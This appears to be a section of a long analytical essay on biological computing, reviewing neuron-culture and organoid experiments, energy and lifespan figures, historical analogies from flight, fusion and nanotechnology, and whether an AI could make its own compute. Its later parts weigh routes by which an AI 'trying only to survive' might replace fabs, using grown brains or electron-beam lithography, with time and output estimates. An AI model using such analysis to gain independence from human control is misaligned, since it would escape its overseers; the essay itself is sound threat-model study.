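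Cells don't try to win a game, so training them with feedback requires some other form of reward. Kagan's team relies on the free energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that nervous systems act to make their surroundings predictable. The cells receive a regular signal after a good move and random noise after a bad one. If the theory holds for neurons in a dish, the network should settle into activity that avoids the noise.

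A simpler explanation may be that the cells adapt to how long the pulses last, whether or not the pulses are predictable. In 2001 Goded Shahaf and Shimon Marom trained rat neurons by stimulating a culture until it gave the response they wanted and then stopping. Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks*, took their feedback settings from Kagan's work. Their cultures received pulses for 0.1 seconds after a correct answer and for 4 seconds after a wrong one.

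Reservoir computing does not try to teach the tissue at all. Pulses go in, the network turns them into a complicated pattern of spikes, and ordinary software learns to read the pattern. With 60 electrodes, the software might compute

answer = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₆₀s₆₀

where s₁ is the number of spikes at the first electrode and w₁ is a weight. The software chooses the weights that give the smallest error on a set of examples, which a laptop can do almost instantly. The reservoir only has to respond in a varied but repeatable way and keep a trace of recent inputs. According to Fischer and colleagues, it may have to be much larger than a trained network to reach the same accuracy, because nobody has tuned it for the task.

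In 2003 Chrisantha Fernando and Sampsa Sojakka used ripples in a bucket of water as a reservoir to tell recordings of the word "zero" from recordings of "one". Because water can do this without learning, good accuracy from a reservoir of neurons doesn't prove that the neurons have learned anything.

### Early experiments, Pong and speech

*Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Schottlender, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) begins its history of the field in 1974, when biologists studied the electrical properties of 400 neurons from a chick embryo in a dish. In 2000 a team connected neurons from a lamprey, an eel-like fish, to a mobile robot. Later teams used cultured neurons to control a simulated animal and a simulated aircraft. One group used rat neurons to move pens at art exhibitions. A camera filmed the drawings, and software turned the film into pulses for the neurons.

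Cortical Labs became widely known in 2022, when Kagan and colleagues reported in the journal *Neuron* that cultured neurons had learned to play Pong, the video game in which a paddle hits a ball. They used about 800,000 human and mouse neurons, according to Wikiwand's *Cortical Labs*. Eight electrodes signaled the ball's position to the cells, and spikes elsewhere on the array moved the paddle. Cultures that received feedback improved within minutes, while those that received none did not, which is good evidence that the feedback mattered. Even the cultures that improved played badly, and the team counted anything over three hits in a row as a long rally.

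In 2023 Hongwei Cai, Feng Guo and colleagues at Indiana University Bloomington reported in *Nature Electronics* that they had used a brain organoid as a reservoir. They turned 240 recordings of eight men speaking Japanese vowels into patterns of pulses, and a simple program learned to name the speaker from the organoid's spikes. The program was right about 51 per cent of the time at first and about 78 per cent after two days of training, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. When the researchers added a drug that stops synapses from changing, accuracy did not improve, so the gain probably came from changes in the tissue. The system identified the speaker rather than what he said, although news reports often call this speech recognition.

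### What newer devices can do

Some of the best evidence for learning in organoids comes from an experiment that Ash Robbins, Tal Sharf and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Cruz, first reported in 2024. They used organoids of mouse cortex to balance a simulated pole on a moving cart. Pulses signalled to the tissue which way the pole was leaning, and the tissue's spikes pushed the cart left or right. When performance dropped, an algorithm sent training pulses to pairs of neurons, favouring pairs that had helped before. With this training, about 46 per cent of cycles met the team's standard for good control, compared with less than 5 per cent when the algorithm chose neurons at random or sent no training pulses. The organoids lost the skill after a 45-minute rest.

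A University of Bristol study shows how much of a result can come from software. The researchers scanned Braille letters with a touch sensor, converted the readings into pulses and sent them to organoids of around 10,000 cells each. New Atlas' *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs* reports that an ordinary machine-learning program identified the letter 61 per cent of the time from the spikes of one organoid and 83 per cent of the time from those of three. The researchers did not train the organoids, but the spikes retained enough information about each letter for the software to recognise it. The software could have used the sensor's readings directly, without the tissue.

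Schottlender and Volkova's team, at Dresden University of Technology, rented a CL1 in Melbourne over the internet and tried to teach a culture to tell a handwritten 0 from a 1. They shrank each image to 16 pixels, one for each of 16 electrodes. They trained a decoder on the culture's responses, then kept the decoder unchanged while giving the culture feedback. In the best session, the decoder was 91.9 per cent accurate before the culture received any feedback, and feedback raised this to 95.6 per cent.

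Even this gain comes from the best of 55 sessions with one method of encoding, all on a single culture. The other methods had one to seven sessions each, and accuracy fell with all of them once feedback began. With four digits instead of two, the best method reached only 50.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The team warns that results might differ in other cultures.

Zhou and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 26 cultures and over 4,000 hours of interaction. Each culture steered a simulated creature around a grid six squares wide in search of food, moving it forward or turning it left or right. The cells received a single number indicating whether the food was to the left, ahead, or to the right or behind. The team tried 1,296 combinations of pulse settings, kept the best 64, and tested each one four more times. Of these, 12 produced consistent learning.

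These 12 scored higher than a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard program that learns by trial and error, after the same number of steps. Each session lasted only 30 to 150 steps, so this is a fair test of learning from very little experience. But a DQN usually needs thousands of steps, so the comparison gives little evidence about which would score higher after more practice. Three lines of ordinary code (turn left if the number is −1, turn right if it is 1, otherwise go forward) would play the game almost perfectly.

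Cortical Labs has since linked 15 CL1s in a system it calls HIVE. According to New Atlas' *Living computers forge a 'hive mind' and work together to outsmart AI*, linking seven of them raised accuracy at recognising symbols from around 80 per cent to 99 per cent. In the grid game, the best single culture got 40 per cent of the maximum score and the DQN about 32 per cent. Several cultures voting on each move got about 70 per cent, and cultures with specialised roles got about 80 per cent.

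Most of the gain in recognising symbols could come from voting. If seven cultures each choose correctly between two symbols 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right in 96.7 per cent of cases. Any set of unreliable devices, living or not, would benefit from voting. New Atlas calls the results preliminary.

Sasitharan Balasubramaniam's laboratory at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln trained a CL1 to play the racing game Mario Kart. According to *Bilim insanları peşine düştü... İnsanların yerini yapay zeka alacak! Beyin hücreleri*, a news report from the Turkish outlet Yeni Akit, this took minutes with reservoir computing, whereas teaching the neurons the whole task could take days. The laboratory also says, in work not yet published, that the culture still remembered the game after training on other tasks.

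*Создан робот на основе искусственных человеческих нейронов* (CNews, November 2026) reported that Cortical Labs had used cultured neurons to guide a robot dog to a target on a simple map. This is the nearest anyone has come to Byrnes's picture of grown brains with robot bodies. Kagan said that robots already control their bodies very well but still struggle with higher-level control, such as adapting quickly to new conditions. The demonstration tested a very simple case of such control, and CNews gives no success rate.

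### Who learned to play Doom

In 2026 Cortical Labs released a video of 200,000 human neurons playing Doom, a 1993 shooting game set in three-dimensional corridors. Sean Cole, an independent researcher, built the system after joining a Stanford University hackathon that used the company's devices. Kagan said in a video that the cells "play a lot like a beginner who's never seen a computer," according to Information Age. Their character finds enemies and shoots at them but dies often.

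The cells receive information about the game as electrical pulses. According to the project's documentation, DOOM Neuron, the game and the learning software run on a separate server. An artificial neural network, the encoder, uses the screen image and measured distances to the walls to set the strength and frequency of the pulses and select the electrodes that deliver them. A decoder then counts spikes at particular electrodes to choose an action. The *neural interface* page assigns three electrodes to moving forward, for example, and three to firing. A standard learning method, proximal policy optimisation, adjusts the network during the game, so the encoder, the cells and the decoder could all be changing at once.

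Critics asked whether the software was doing all the learning. In the project notes for *doom-neuron*, Cole (username SeanCole02) replies that the decoder only adds up weighted spikes, so it has little room to learn the game by itself. When he replaced the cells' spikes with random ones, or with none, the system did not learn. *Scientific American* reports that the combined system did better than the algorithm alone.

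These tests show that the signal passed through the cells, but not that the cells learned. If each pattern of pulses reliably produced a particular pattern of spikes, the encoder could learn which pulses to send, and the system would improve even if the cells never changed. Replacing the real spikes with random ones would still stop the learning, because the encoder's pulses would no longer affect the output.

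Cole's other test is better. He froze the encoder and still saw the reward improve, so the improvement had to come from the cells or the decoder. But the notes do not include how much the reward rose, how many cultures he tried, or whether he also froze the decoder, which the default settings leave free to change. According to the notes, a more complex decoder tended to start playing the game itself, though random spikes from the company's simulator may have caused this.

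To find out whether the cells are learning, researchers could freeze the encoder and decoder, then give some cultures real feedback and others feedback unrelated to their play. If only the cultures with real feedback improved, the cells would be learning. For now, the video shows that neurons can be one part of a system that plays Doom. The pole-balancing and grid experiments are better evidence that cultures learn.

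### Neurons, watts and lifespans

Published sources disagree about how many neurons a CL1 contains. The Dresden team, which used units in Melbourne for its experiment, gives about 800,000. The survey by Schottlender and colleagues gives eight million, which is probably a factor-of-ten error. Information Age reports about 200,000 in each of the 120 units in Cortical Labs' Melbourne data centre, and the company's product page gives no figure. According to Scientific American, a unit "can house about 800,000" neurons and the Doom system used 200,000. The higher number may therefore be the approximate capacity and the lower one the number in some working units, but the two figures for Melbourne still conflict.

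In August 2026 the National University of Singapore's medical school, the data-centre company DayOne and Cortical Labs showed a rack of 20 CL1s. NUS Medicine (2026) calls it a prototype for a biological data centre and says it offers a way to expand AI with "significantly lower power intensity". Stan (2026) points out in *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* that the announcement contains no energy figures. Cortical Labs has said that each unit uses about 25 watts and a full rack uses 800 to 1,000 watts.

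| | Neurons | Power | Power per neuron | Compared with the brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 86 billion | 20 W | 0.23 nanowatts | 1 |
| CL1 at full capacity | 800,000 | 25 W | 31 microwatts | 130,000 times |
| Singapore rack | 16 million | 800–1,000 W | 50–63 microwatts | 215,000–270,000 times |
| CL1 in Melbourne | 200,000 | 30 W | 150 microwatts | 645,000 times |

Almost none of this power goes to computing. At the brain's rate, 800,000 neurons would use about 0.2 milliwatts, less than a hundred-thousandth of the 25 watts. The rest runs the life support, the electronics that send pulses and record spikes, and the built-in computer. A larger culture could share much of this equipment, so grown tissue may not always be this inefficient, but nobody has yet built a device that benefits from the brain's efficiency. Barros, López Bernal and Scherer (2026) say in *Biological-Hybrid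 Intelligence* that any claim of saving energy must count the power used to maintain the culture, record from it, stimulate it and run the digital controls.

Matching the brain's number of neurons would take about 107,500 CL1s at full capacity, which would draw 2.7 megawatts. Ware gives a price of $35,000 each in *World's first computer that combines human brain with silicon now available*, so they would cost about $3.8 billion in total. The neurons would still be in separate dishes rather than in one brain.

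No published benchmark compares the Singapore rack with ordinary servers, according to IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026). CNews says that computers with 16 million living neurons learned in two days to recognise speech and identify the speaker. NUS Medicine mentions no such test, and the description closely matches Cai's organoid experiment of 2023, so CNews may have mixed them up.

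In the Dresden experiment, the culture took about three hours to go through 1,000 digits, or 10.8 seconds each. At that speed, a 25-watt CL1 would use about 270 joules to judge whether one image was a 0 or a 1. A B200 chip, at its rated speed, would use about 0.2 joules to produce one word with a trillion-weight language model, which is a far larger calculation. Much of the culture's time went on feedback and waiting, so a faster procedure would use less energy, but it would have to be more than a thousand times faster to match the chip's energy use. A program that multiplied each of the 16 pixel values by a fixed number and added up the results would probably tell a 0 from a 1 just as well.

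The neurons also have to be replaced. Cortical Labs says the CL1 keeps them alive for up to six months. The Swiss company FinalSpark, which rents out access to organoids over the internet, keeps them alive for two to twelve weeks, according to the survey by Schottlender and colleagues. Hon Weng Chong, Cortical Labs' founder, told Information Age that the company had kept cells alive for 500 days, though it has to change the tubing every five to six months.

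Zhou and colleagues' neurons took 90 days to mature. If a culture takes three months to grow and then works for six, an operator must keep one batch growing for every two in use. Even 500 days is less than a tenth of the 15 years a grown brain might need for growth and training.

### Claims and criticism

The Pong paper caused an argument because Kagan and colleagues described the cultures as showing sentience. In 2023 Fuat Balcı and other researchers replied in the same journal that the experiment did not justify calling the cells sentient or intelligent. Kagan and colleagues answered that they had defined sentience narrowly, as responding to sensory signals through adaptive internal processes, and that the field needed an agreed vocabulary. The claim is defensible under that definition, but most readers would take "sentience" to mean that the cells feel something, and the experiment gives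 no evidence of that.

In November 2025 the medical news site STAT reported that some pioneers of organoid research feared that inflated claims about biological computing could backfire. Researchers use organoids mainly to study disease, so public alarm about thinking tissue in a dish could damage research unrelated to computing.

Cortical Labs' experiments fit what Chong and Kagan have told reporters much better than they fit the company's advertising. On its home page, the company says that its neural systems need minimal energy and training data "to master complex tasks". In its launch material for the Melbourne centre, it called the technology "a practical alternative to energy-intensive AI expansion". Chong told Information Age that biocomputing is "not meant to replace traditional silicon", and he expects it to help mainly in robots and drones. When Scientific American asked about the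 cells, Kagan compared wondering whether they like Doom to wondering whether a computer likes its reward function. He also said that a pocket calculator would always beat him at long division.

Guo told Scientific American that silicon would need at least a million times the brain's power to provide similar computing. Schottlender and colleagues give figures in their survey that produce such a ratio. They estimate that the brain performs about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on 20 watts, and compare it with the supercomputer El Capitan, which draws 29.6 megawatts, about 1.5 million times as much. But 10¹⁸ is ten times the top of Carlsmith's range, and El Capitan's rating, like Frontier's, is for 64-bit numbers. At the B200's rated efficiency, 10¹⁸ operations a second would take about 220 kilowatts, or 11,000 times the brain's power. These comparisons are also with a whole brain, and no culture in a dish has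 shown anything like a brain's ability, so the brain's efficiency isn't yet evidence that cultures compute efficiently.

### What still comes from a fab

Every device described here depends on chips. The CL1's neurons grow on a silicon chip, and the unit contains a computer that runs the experiment. The Doom system also used a server, and Cole tested it with software for Nvidia's GPUs, so in that case the neurons increased the amount of conventional computing instead of replacing it.

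The electrodes are not hard to make. The Dresden team describes the CL1's array as 64 electrodes, 60 of them usable, on 8 square millimetres. They are therefore about a third of a millimetre apart, with roughly 13,000 neurons for each usable electrode. Bernhard Wolfrum's group at the Technical University of Munich has made arrays with an inkjet printer and used them to record from heart-muscle cells. An array like the one in ETH Zurich's logic-gate experiments, with 26,400 electrodes, is harder to make. It needs switches and amplifiers built into the same piece of silicon, so it would have to come from a chip factory, though not a very advanced one.

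Barros and colleagues list three alternatives to electrode arrays. In optogenetics, biologists give neurons a light-sensitive protein so that a flash of light makes them fire. In calcium imaging, a dye or protein glows when a neuron is active, and a camera records the glow. These two methods could replace the electrodes, but the cameras and most of the light sources come from semiconductor factories. In patch clamping, a researcher presses a fine glass tube against a single cell. A researcher can make the tube with a heater, but the method reaches only a few cells at a time.

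The signals also need amplifying, which is possible without chips. In the 1920s, decades before the transistor, physiologists recorded spikes from single nerve fibres with vacuum-tube amplifiers. An engineer could probably build a small living-neuron computer from tubes, printed electrodes and wire. It would be bulky and slow to respond, and nobody appears to have tried to build one.

The only chip-free interface known to work at full scale is the one that grows in a body. Eyes, ears and skin turn light, sound and touch into spikes, and muscles turn spikes into movement. Sergiu Pașca's group has grown a small piece of such a system by joining organoids of cortex, spinal cord and muscle so that stimulating the cortex made the muscle contract. To avoid chips completely, an AI would have to grow the senses and muscles along with the brain, and would end up with something close to an animal.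 If it kept Byrnes's robots, grown brains could replace GPUs, but every robot and vat would still need simpler chips from an old fab, a salvage crew or an electron-beam workshop.

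## From proof that something exists to a way of building it

The human brain shows that the laws of nature allow an organ that grows by itself and thinks on 20 watts. It doesn't show how anyone could make such an organ by other means, what that would cost, how long it would take, or whether the maker could control the result. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the brain, and the only instructions it left are in the genome. Every natural example has also had a living body and a childhood in which to develop.

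An existing thing is stronger evidence that a new one can be built when the two are closely alike. In *Molecular engineering*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (1981) gives the example of a clock made of zirconium. We can be confident it would work without building one, because clockmakers already use similar metals, whereas designing a clock from scratch is much harder. An ordinary human brain grown in an artificial womb would similarly be a small change from something that already works. Byrnes's oversized brains, with chilled coolant and radio links, are further from anything in nature.

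Drexler also points out that a thing's absence from nature is no evidence that engineers can't make it, because evolution could only reach designs through small steps. No animal has bones of graphite composite or nerves of copper wire, although composites are stronger than bone and wires carry signals faster than neurons.

People have argued from nature to engineering before, and some of those arguments are old enough to check.

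### Birds and aeroplanes

Anyone who had seen a bird knew that something heavier than air could fly, but the Wright brothers did not make their first powered flight until 1903. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo guessed that the date depended on engine power per kilogram, and he hired a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, to collect figures for early engines. The figures rose over time and reached the level of bird muscle at about the time that people first flew. Kokotajlo concludes that engines determined the decade in which the aeroplane was invented, and that insight and experiment determined who invented it. The data are patchy, and for many steam engines the weight used is that of a whole locomotive, which makes the early figures too low. Kokotajlo calls the precedent weak evidence.

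The inventors did not need to understand how birds fly first. Early enthusiasts watched buzzards soar without flapping and couldn't explain it, because few of them realised that air moves up and down as well as sideways. They built aircraft with fixed wings and propellers, which no bird has, and these were at first very inefficient. AI Impacts (2020), a research group that compares evolved designs with engineered ones, has estimated how much weight various flyers can carry, and how far, on a given amount of energy.

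| Flyer | Kilograms × metres per joule | Metres per kilojoule |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.21 | 350,000 |
| Wandering albatross | 2.2 | 240 |
| Wright Flyer (1903) | 0.042 | 0.13 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.61 | 0.0021 |
| Airbus Zephyr S, a solar-powered drone | 112 | 1,490 |

The Wright Flyer flew even though it was about 50 times less efficient than an albatross at moving weight. The Zephyr is about 50 times more efficient than the albatross. The butterfly goes much further than any machine on a kilojoule, mainly because it weighs about half a gram. These rankings can change quickly. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020), the first version of the comparison, had the animals leading on both measures, but adding a single aircraft in 2022 reversed one of them.

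The silicon chip is the counterpart of the aeroplane in computing. Kokotajlo wrote his essay to argue that AI developers can make up for what they don't understand about brains by building bigger networks, much as a powerful engine makes up for a crude wing. A brain ten times larger would burn ten times the energy and could not get through the birth canal, so evolution had to find complicated designs that fit in a small skull. Engineers don't face these limits. He therefore thinks that the brain's complexity is almost no evidence that advanced AI is far off. He argues that anyone who objects that brains have some special property must show both that AI needs the property and that developers won't soon find it.

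Growing a brain in a vat is more like raising a bird than building an airplane. Farmers have hatched chickens for thousands of years without understanding flight, but they start from an egg, and Lee is right that nobody is close to building a bird that can land on a branch. A grower also can't use Kokotajlo's shortcut. The Wrights could ignore feathers because they weren't using any, but someone who uses natural neurons has to supply everything those neurons need, starting with blood vessels. The history of flight therefore supports the expectation of thinking machines made of silicon much more than it supports Byrnes's vats.

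### The Sun and fusion power

Fusion shows that a natural example can be of little help in working out how to build something. The Sun's core releases only about 280 watts per cubic metre. A human brain, at 20 watts in about 1.4 litres, releases some 50 times as much heat for its size. The Sun shines brightly because it is enormous, and its own gravity holds the hot gas together for billions of years. A power station can't copy that, so most designs use two heavier forms of hydrogen, which fuse more easily, and heat them to around 150 million degrees, ten times the temperature of the Sun's core. Powerful magnets have to hold the hot gas in place instead of gravity.

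By the end of the 1930s, physicists had worked out the fusion reactions that power the Sun. In 1955 Homi Bhabha, the Indian physicist who presided over the first United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control fusion within two decades. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California first got more energy out of a fuel pellet than its lasers had put in, producing 3.15 megajoules from 2.05, though the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid.

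Fusion engineers have to build machinery to replace the Sun's gravity, and anyone growing a brain outside a body has to build machinery to replace the body. Growing a brain is easier in one way, because brains work at a convenient size and a grower can reuse the natural process unchanged. But fusion engineers had a good theory of what they were trying to do, and nobody has a comparable theory of how a brain grows.

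### Cells and molecular manufacturing

In his 1959 talk *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, the physicist Richard Feynman suggested that machines could build smaller machines, which could build even smaller ones, down towards the scale of molecules. He said that cells already stored information and made things at that scale. He also said that his own brain had far more working parts than any computer of the time, in much less space, and that he wanted to make parts smaller than the brain's.

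Drexler proposed building up from molecules. His paper matches the parts of cells with the parts of machines. Collagen fibres serve as cables, a bacterium's tail acts as a drive shaft with a motor, and the ribosome is a production line that follows stored instructions. A ribosome contains more than 50 different proteins, which can assemble themselves into a working whole in a test tube. Under Drexler's plan, chemists would first learn to design new proteins, then use them to build machines that could hold molecules in exact positions, and finally use those machines to make a second generation from harder materials that would work without water.

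Computers were one of the uses Drexler had in mind. He estimated that a cube a ten-thousandth of a millimetre across could hold one bit or perform one logical operation, so a cubic centimetre could contain 10¹⁵ of these elements, about 14,000 times the number of synapses in the same volume of human brain. No step of his plan uses lithography. He thought that anyone who called the plan infeasible would have to believe that protein design would stay out of reach, that proteins couldn't form complex machines, or that protein machines couldn't build their successors. He also said it would be foolish to underestimate the time and effort required.

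Drexler was right about protein design. In 2003 David Baker's group at the University of Washington made a protein with a shape not known in nature, and Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for such work. Drexler had also predicted that designing proteins would be easier than predicting the shapes of natural ones, which software could not do reliably until 2020. But the first stage, designing a new protein, took 22 years, and 45 years after the paper nobody has demonstrated a protein machine that builds second-generation machines.

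The best-known critic of the plan was Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces the open letters he and Drexler exchanged. Smalley had argued that a device could not place atoms one at a time, because its fingers would be too fat and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler answered that enzymes and ribosomes have no such fingers and neither did his designs. Smalley accepted the comparison with enzymes, but replied that enzymes work in water and that living things can't make a crystal of silicon, steel or copper. He argued that a device relying on such chemistry could make little beyond "the meat and bone of biology", and that one working without water would need chemistry that nobody knew.

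Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes or cells. Conveyors and positioning arms would bring molecules together, and position would determine which reaction took place. In his last reply, Smalley said that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, and that the method would work for very few reactions.

Smalley overstated enzymes' need for water. In the 1980s Alexander Klibanov's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had shown that some enzymes work in solvents containing almost none. In a 2004 letter reprinted in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote that he had heard of no scientist willing to endorse Smalley's claim about water. But Smalley had found a limit to the evidence from cells. Cells show that protein machines can work in water, whereas Drexler's second generation of machines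 was supposed to be made of something else and work dry. He could argue for those machines only by analogy.

Enthusiasts overlooked this gap when they forecast dates. In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, Kurzweil (2003) expected molecular assembly to be helping to overcome disease and poverty by the 2020s. The company Zyvex said that nature provides "empirical proof of functioning molecular machines in the form of life", which is true but doesn't show when people could build such machines.

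Smalley's objection does not apply to grown brains, since a brain is made in water from the materials he allowed. But it does count against the more ambitious route from ribosomes that Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

### Three routes to a grown computer

Byrnes's phrase "brain-like computing devices" could cover unmodified brain tissue, brain tissue re-engineered to grow differently, or an artificial equivalent that assembles itself from other molecules. The brain is much better evidence for some of these than for others.

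| Route | What laboratories have done | What nobody can yet do |
|---|---|---|
| Natural tissue | Grown organoids from skin cells; joined several brain regions; kept a dead pig's brain supplied for hours; taught cultures simple tasks | Run a blood supply through thick tissue outside an animal; grow a whole brain in the right layout; keep it working for decades; educate it |
| Re-engineered growth | Switched genes on and off in neurons; shifted the borders between brain areas; enlarged an animal's cortex | Predict a finished brain from its altered genes; add a way to load or copy what it knows |
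| Artificial equivalent | Designed proteins to order; made small logic circuits out of DNA | Build a self-assembled computer that competes with even an old chip; make one that copies itself |

A living body already does every missing step for natural tissue, so no discovery about physics could show that these steps are impossible. The obstacles are all about supporting the tissue and giving it enough time. They have to be overcome in a fixed order, because nobody can find out whether a grown brain lasts 20 years, or how to teach it, until somebody has supplied it with blood.

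Re-engineered growth also has a natural precedent. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzees', and the two species' ancestors separated only six or seven million years ago, so changes to a genome can greatly enlarge a brain and leave it working. Biologists have begun to copy some of these changes. In 2020 a team that included Wieland Huttner of the Max Planck Institute in Dresden reported putting a gene found only in humans into marmosets, small monkeys with smooth brains. The foetuses' cortexes grew larger and began to fold. The team ended the pregnancies at about 100 days, two-thirds of the normal length, so nobody knows whether the larger cortex would have made the monkeys more intelligent or harmed their health. A sperm whale's brain weighs about eight kilograms, so a living brain can be too big to fit in a human skull. No animal has a brain that can load information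 the way a computer loads a file, so there is no natural precedent for the change that would be most useful to an AI.

The designer of an artificial equivalent could build in that feature from the start by giving every stored number an address. But the existing examples are tiny. In 2011 Lulu Qian and Erik Winfree at the California Institute of Technology mixed 130 strands of DNA that together calculated the square roots of numbers up to 15. The answer took hours to appear, and the strands came from a supplier's synthesis machines. The brain proves that one kind of grown matter can compute, but it doesn't show that DNA or designed proteins could run an AI.

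The evidence is therefore strongest for natural tissue, the least convenient product. There is hardly any precedent for the artificial equivalent that would suit an AI best.

### How far thinking can hurry growth

Cotra thinks advanced AI might overcome these obstacles quickly and overtake the existing industry with the bacteria-like machines she describes, while Lee thinks the biological route could take decades. In the debate, Cotra pictures superintelligent systems in a data centre directing people and robots to do the laboratory research. Both recognise that they disagree about how fast a mind far more intelligent than a human's could discover radically new technology.

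In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gives a reason to expect fast progress. She thinks AI systems will soon do AI research without people, and that the systems they produce will learn new skills, including mining and chipmaking, from far less data than today's systems need. After that, she expects progress to depend mainly on deploying the AI widely and building enough robots. This argument is reasonable for skills that people already have, such as running fabs, because an AI can learn from what they do. But nobody grows brains in vats yet, so most of the data on how to do it does not exist.

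To get that data, somebody has to grow tissue and wait. Suppose a research team spends a month designing an experiment and the tissue then takes six months to grow. If an AI does the design a thousand times faster, the month becomes about 43 minutes, but the cycle only falls from seven months to about six. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* divides the work of fabs in a similar way. It suggests that AI might do the engineers' work 100 to 1,000 times faster and the planning ten times faster, though its title is cautious about the industry as a whole.

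Better thinking could still reduce the number of cycles, and a good first guess could save years. Drexler's distinction between scientists and engineers applies here, because a grower needs only one recipe that works and doesn't have to understand all the ones that fail.

Running many trials at once would save more time than anything else. Suppose one recipe in a thousand gives tissue a working blood supply, and each takes three months to test. A laboratory that tried them one after another would take about 250 years on average to find one that works. With 3,000 vats running side by side, it would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success in the first three months. Statisticians have known since the 1940s how to test 23 ingredients in 24 batches by varying many at once, but the method relies on the ingredients' effects adding up. In living tissue they often don't, and the number of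 batches needed then grows quickly.

Parallel trials help least when each question depends on the last answer. Researchers can search for a good blood supply in thousands of vats at once, but they can't test a teaching method for ten-year-old brains until they have grown a brain for ten years. Early warning signs would shorten some of the wait. For instance, the marks on DNA that Arlotta's group used to tell the age of organoids might show after two months that a recipe was going wrong. Researchers would first have to follow a few brains to adulthood to learn which early signs predict a good one.

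Simulation could replace some experiments. Engineers can already calculate how oxygen spreads through tissue and how liquid flows through vessels, so an AI could design the vessels on a computer. Simulating the cells is far harder. In 2022 Zaida Luthey-Schulten's group at the University of Illinois published a three-dimensional simulation of 20 minutes in the life of a bacterium that biologists had reduced to fewer than 500 genes. A human cell has about 20,000 protein-coding genes and tens of thousands of times the volume, and a brain has billions of cells that develop over years.

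The best evidence for Cotra's optimism is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. It predicts in minutes a shape that could take a laboratory months or years to measure, without simulating the physics step by step. But DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over half a century. An AI developing a similar program for growing brains would need records of a great many brains growing, including some that failed to develop properly. It could collect many short records quickly, but each long one would take as long as the growth it recorded.

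Lee's estimate of decades is based on human companies with human budgets, so it may be too long for an AI that ran a hundred thousand vats. The same doubt applies to cultivated meat. *Cultivated meat isn't necessarily a solved problem under AGI* argues for caution about how much AI would help, but its author concedes to a commenter that most of the conclusions would fail if superintelligence followed soon after human-level AI. Even so, testing a brain takes much longer than testing a piece of muscle.

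The machines that Cotra has in mind would be much faster to experiment on than brains. If a bacterium divides every half hour, an experimenter can follow 48 generations a day, or about 263,000 in the 15 years that one brain might need to mature. An AI that was good at biology would probably learn to engineer microbes long before its first brain had matured. If it overtook today's industry, it would more likely do so with something like a bacterium than with a brain, but it would still have to work out how to make bacteria compute.

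### Electron beams instead of brains

Byrnes's other answer to the objection about fabs is to keep using silicon but make the chips with electron-beam lithography. A narrow beam of electrons draws the circuit spot by spot on a wafer coated with a sensitive film, whereas ordinary lithography exposes a whole pattern at once through a stencil called a mask. An electron-beam machine is far simpler than ASML's most advanced equipment, which vaporises 50,000 droplets of tin a second to make its light and took more than 30 years to go from concept to commercial use, according to the University of Illinois' *Computer creation and supply chains*.

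The drawback is speed. The writing time is

t = D × A / I

where D is the electric charge that the film needs per square centimetre, A is the area to draw and I is the beam's current. A common film needs about 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre. A large AI processor covers about eight square centimetres, and if the pattern fills half of that, the beam must deliver 400 microcoulombs for each layer. At a current of 10 nanoamperes this takes 11 hours, and at one nanoampere, which gives a finer beam, it takes four and a half days. One of ASML's latest machines exposes more than 200 wafers an hour with about 60 such processors on each, or one processor every 0.3 seconds. It is between 130,000 and 1.3 million times faster.

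Byrnes's picture of square kilometres of warehouses with millions of machines is therefore about right for an AI trying to match the human chip industry. An AI trying only to survive could manage with much less. Suppose a processor has 20 layers fine enough to need the beam, simpler optical equipment prints the rest, and half the finished processors fail. Each working processor then takes 19 to 185 days of machine time, including the failures. A thousand machines would make roughly 2,000 to 20,000 a year, or 30,000 to 300,000 in the time one grown brain might need. The AI would also need memory chips.

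The chip industry already uses electron beams to draw the masks for ordinary lithography. The newest mask-writing machines use more than 250,000 beams at once, though the plate that switches the beams on and off is itself a chip. The industry doesn't draw whole wafers this way because light is so much cheaper at large scale. X-ray lithography also lost out to ordinary lithography. According to SemiAnalysis' *How to kill 2 monopolies with 1 tool*, researchers made the first working devices with X-rays in 1972 and IBM built chips with them in the 1990s, but ordinary lithography kept improving, so nobody had a reason to solve the remaining problems. Both cases support Byrnes's view that today's supply chain is so complicated because companies compete on cost.

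Besides printing patterns, making a chip requires purifying silicon until it contains less than about one foreign atom in a billion, growing it into crystals, and then etching, coating and heating it through hundreds of steps. The simplest versions of these steps need little equipment. In 2021 Sam Zeloof, a student, made chips with 100 transistors each in his parents' garage in New Jersey, compared with 208 billion in an Nvidia B200. He bought his silicon and chemicals, and his transistors were about as coarse as those of the early 1970s. An AI could start with chips closer to Zeloof's and improve them while its salvaged chips lasted. It could work quickly because faults in a bad batch show up within weeks.

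A warehouse of electron-beam machines is still a chip factory. If it worked, it would show that a fab can be simple, not that an AI could manage without one. Only grown hardware offers a way to do without a fab. But Byrnes only has to answer the objection that an AI would run out of chips. He can do that with electron beams, using steps that people have already carried out, although nobody has yet done them all without the rest of industry. Growing brains would require several steps that nobody has carried out.

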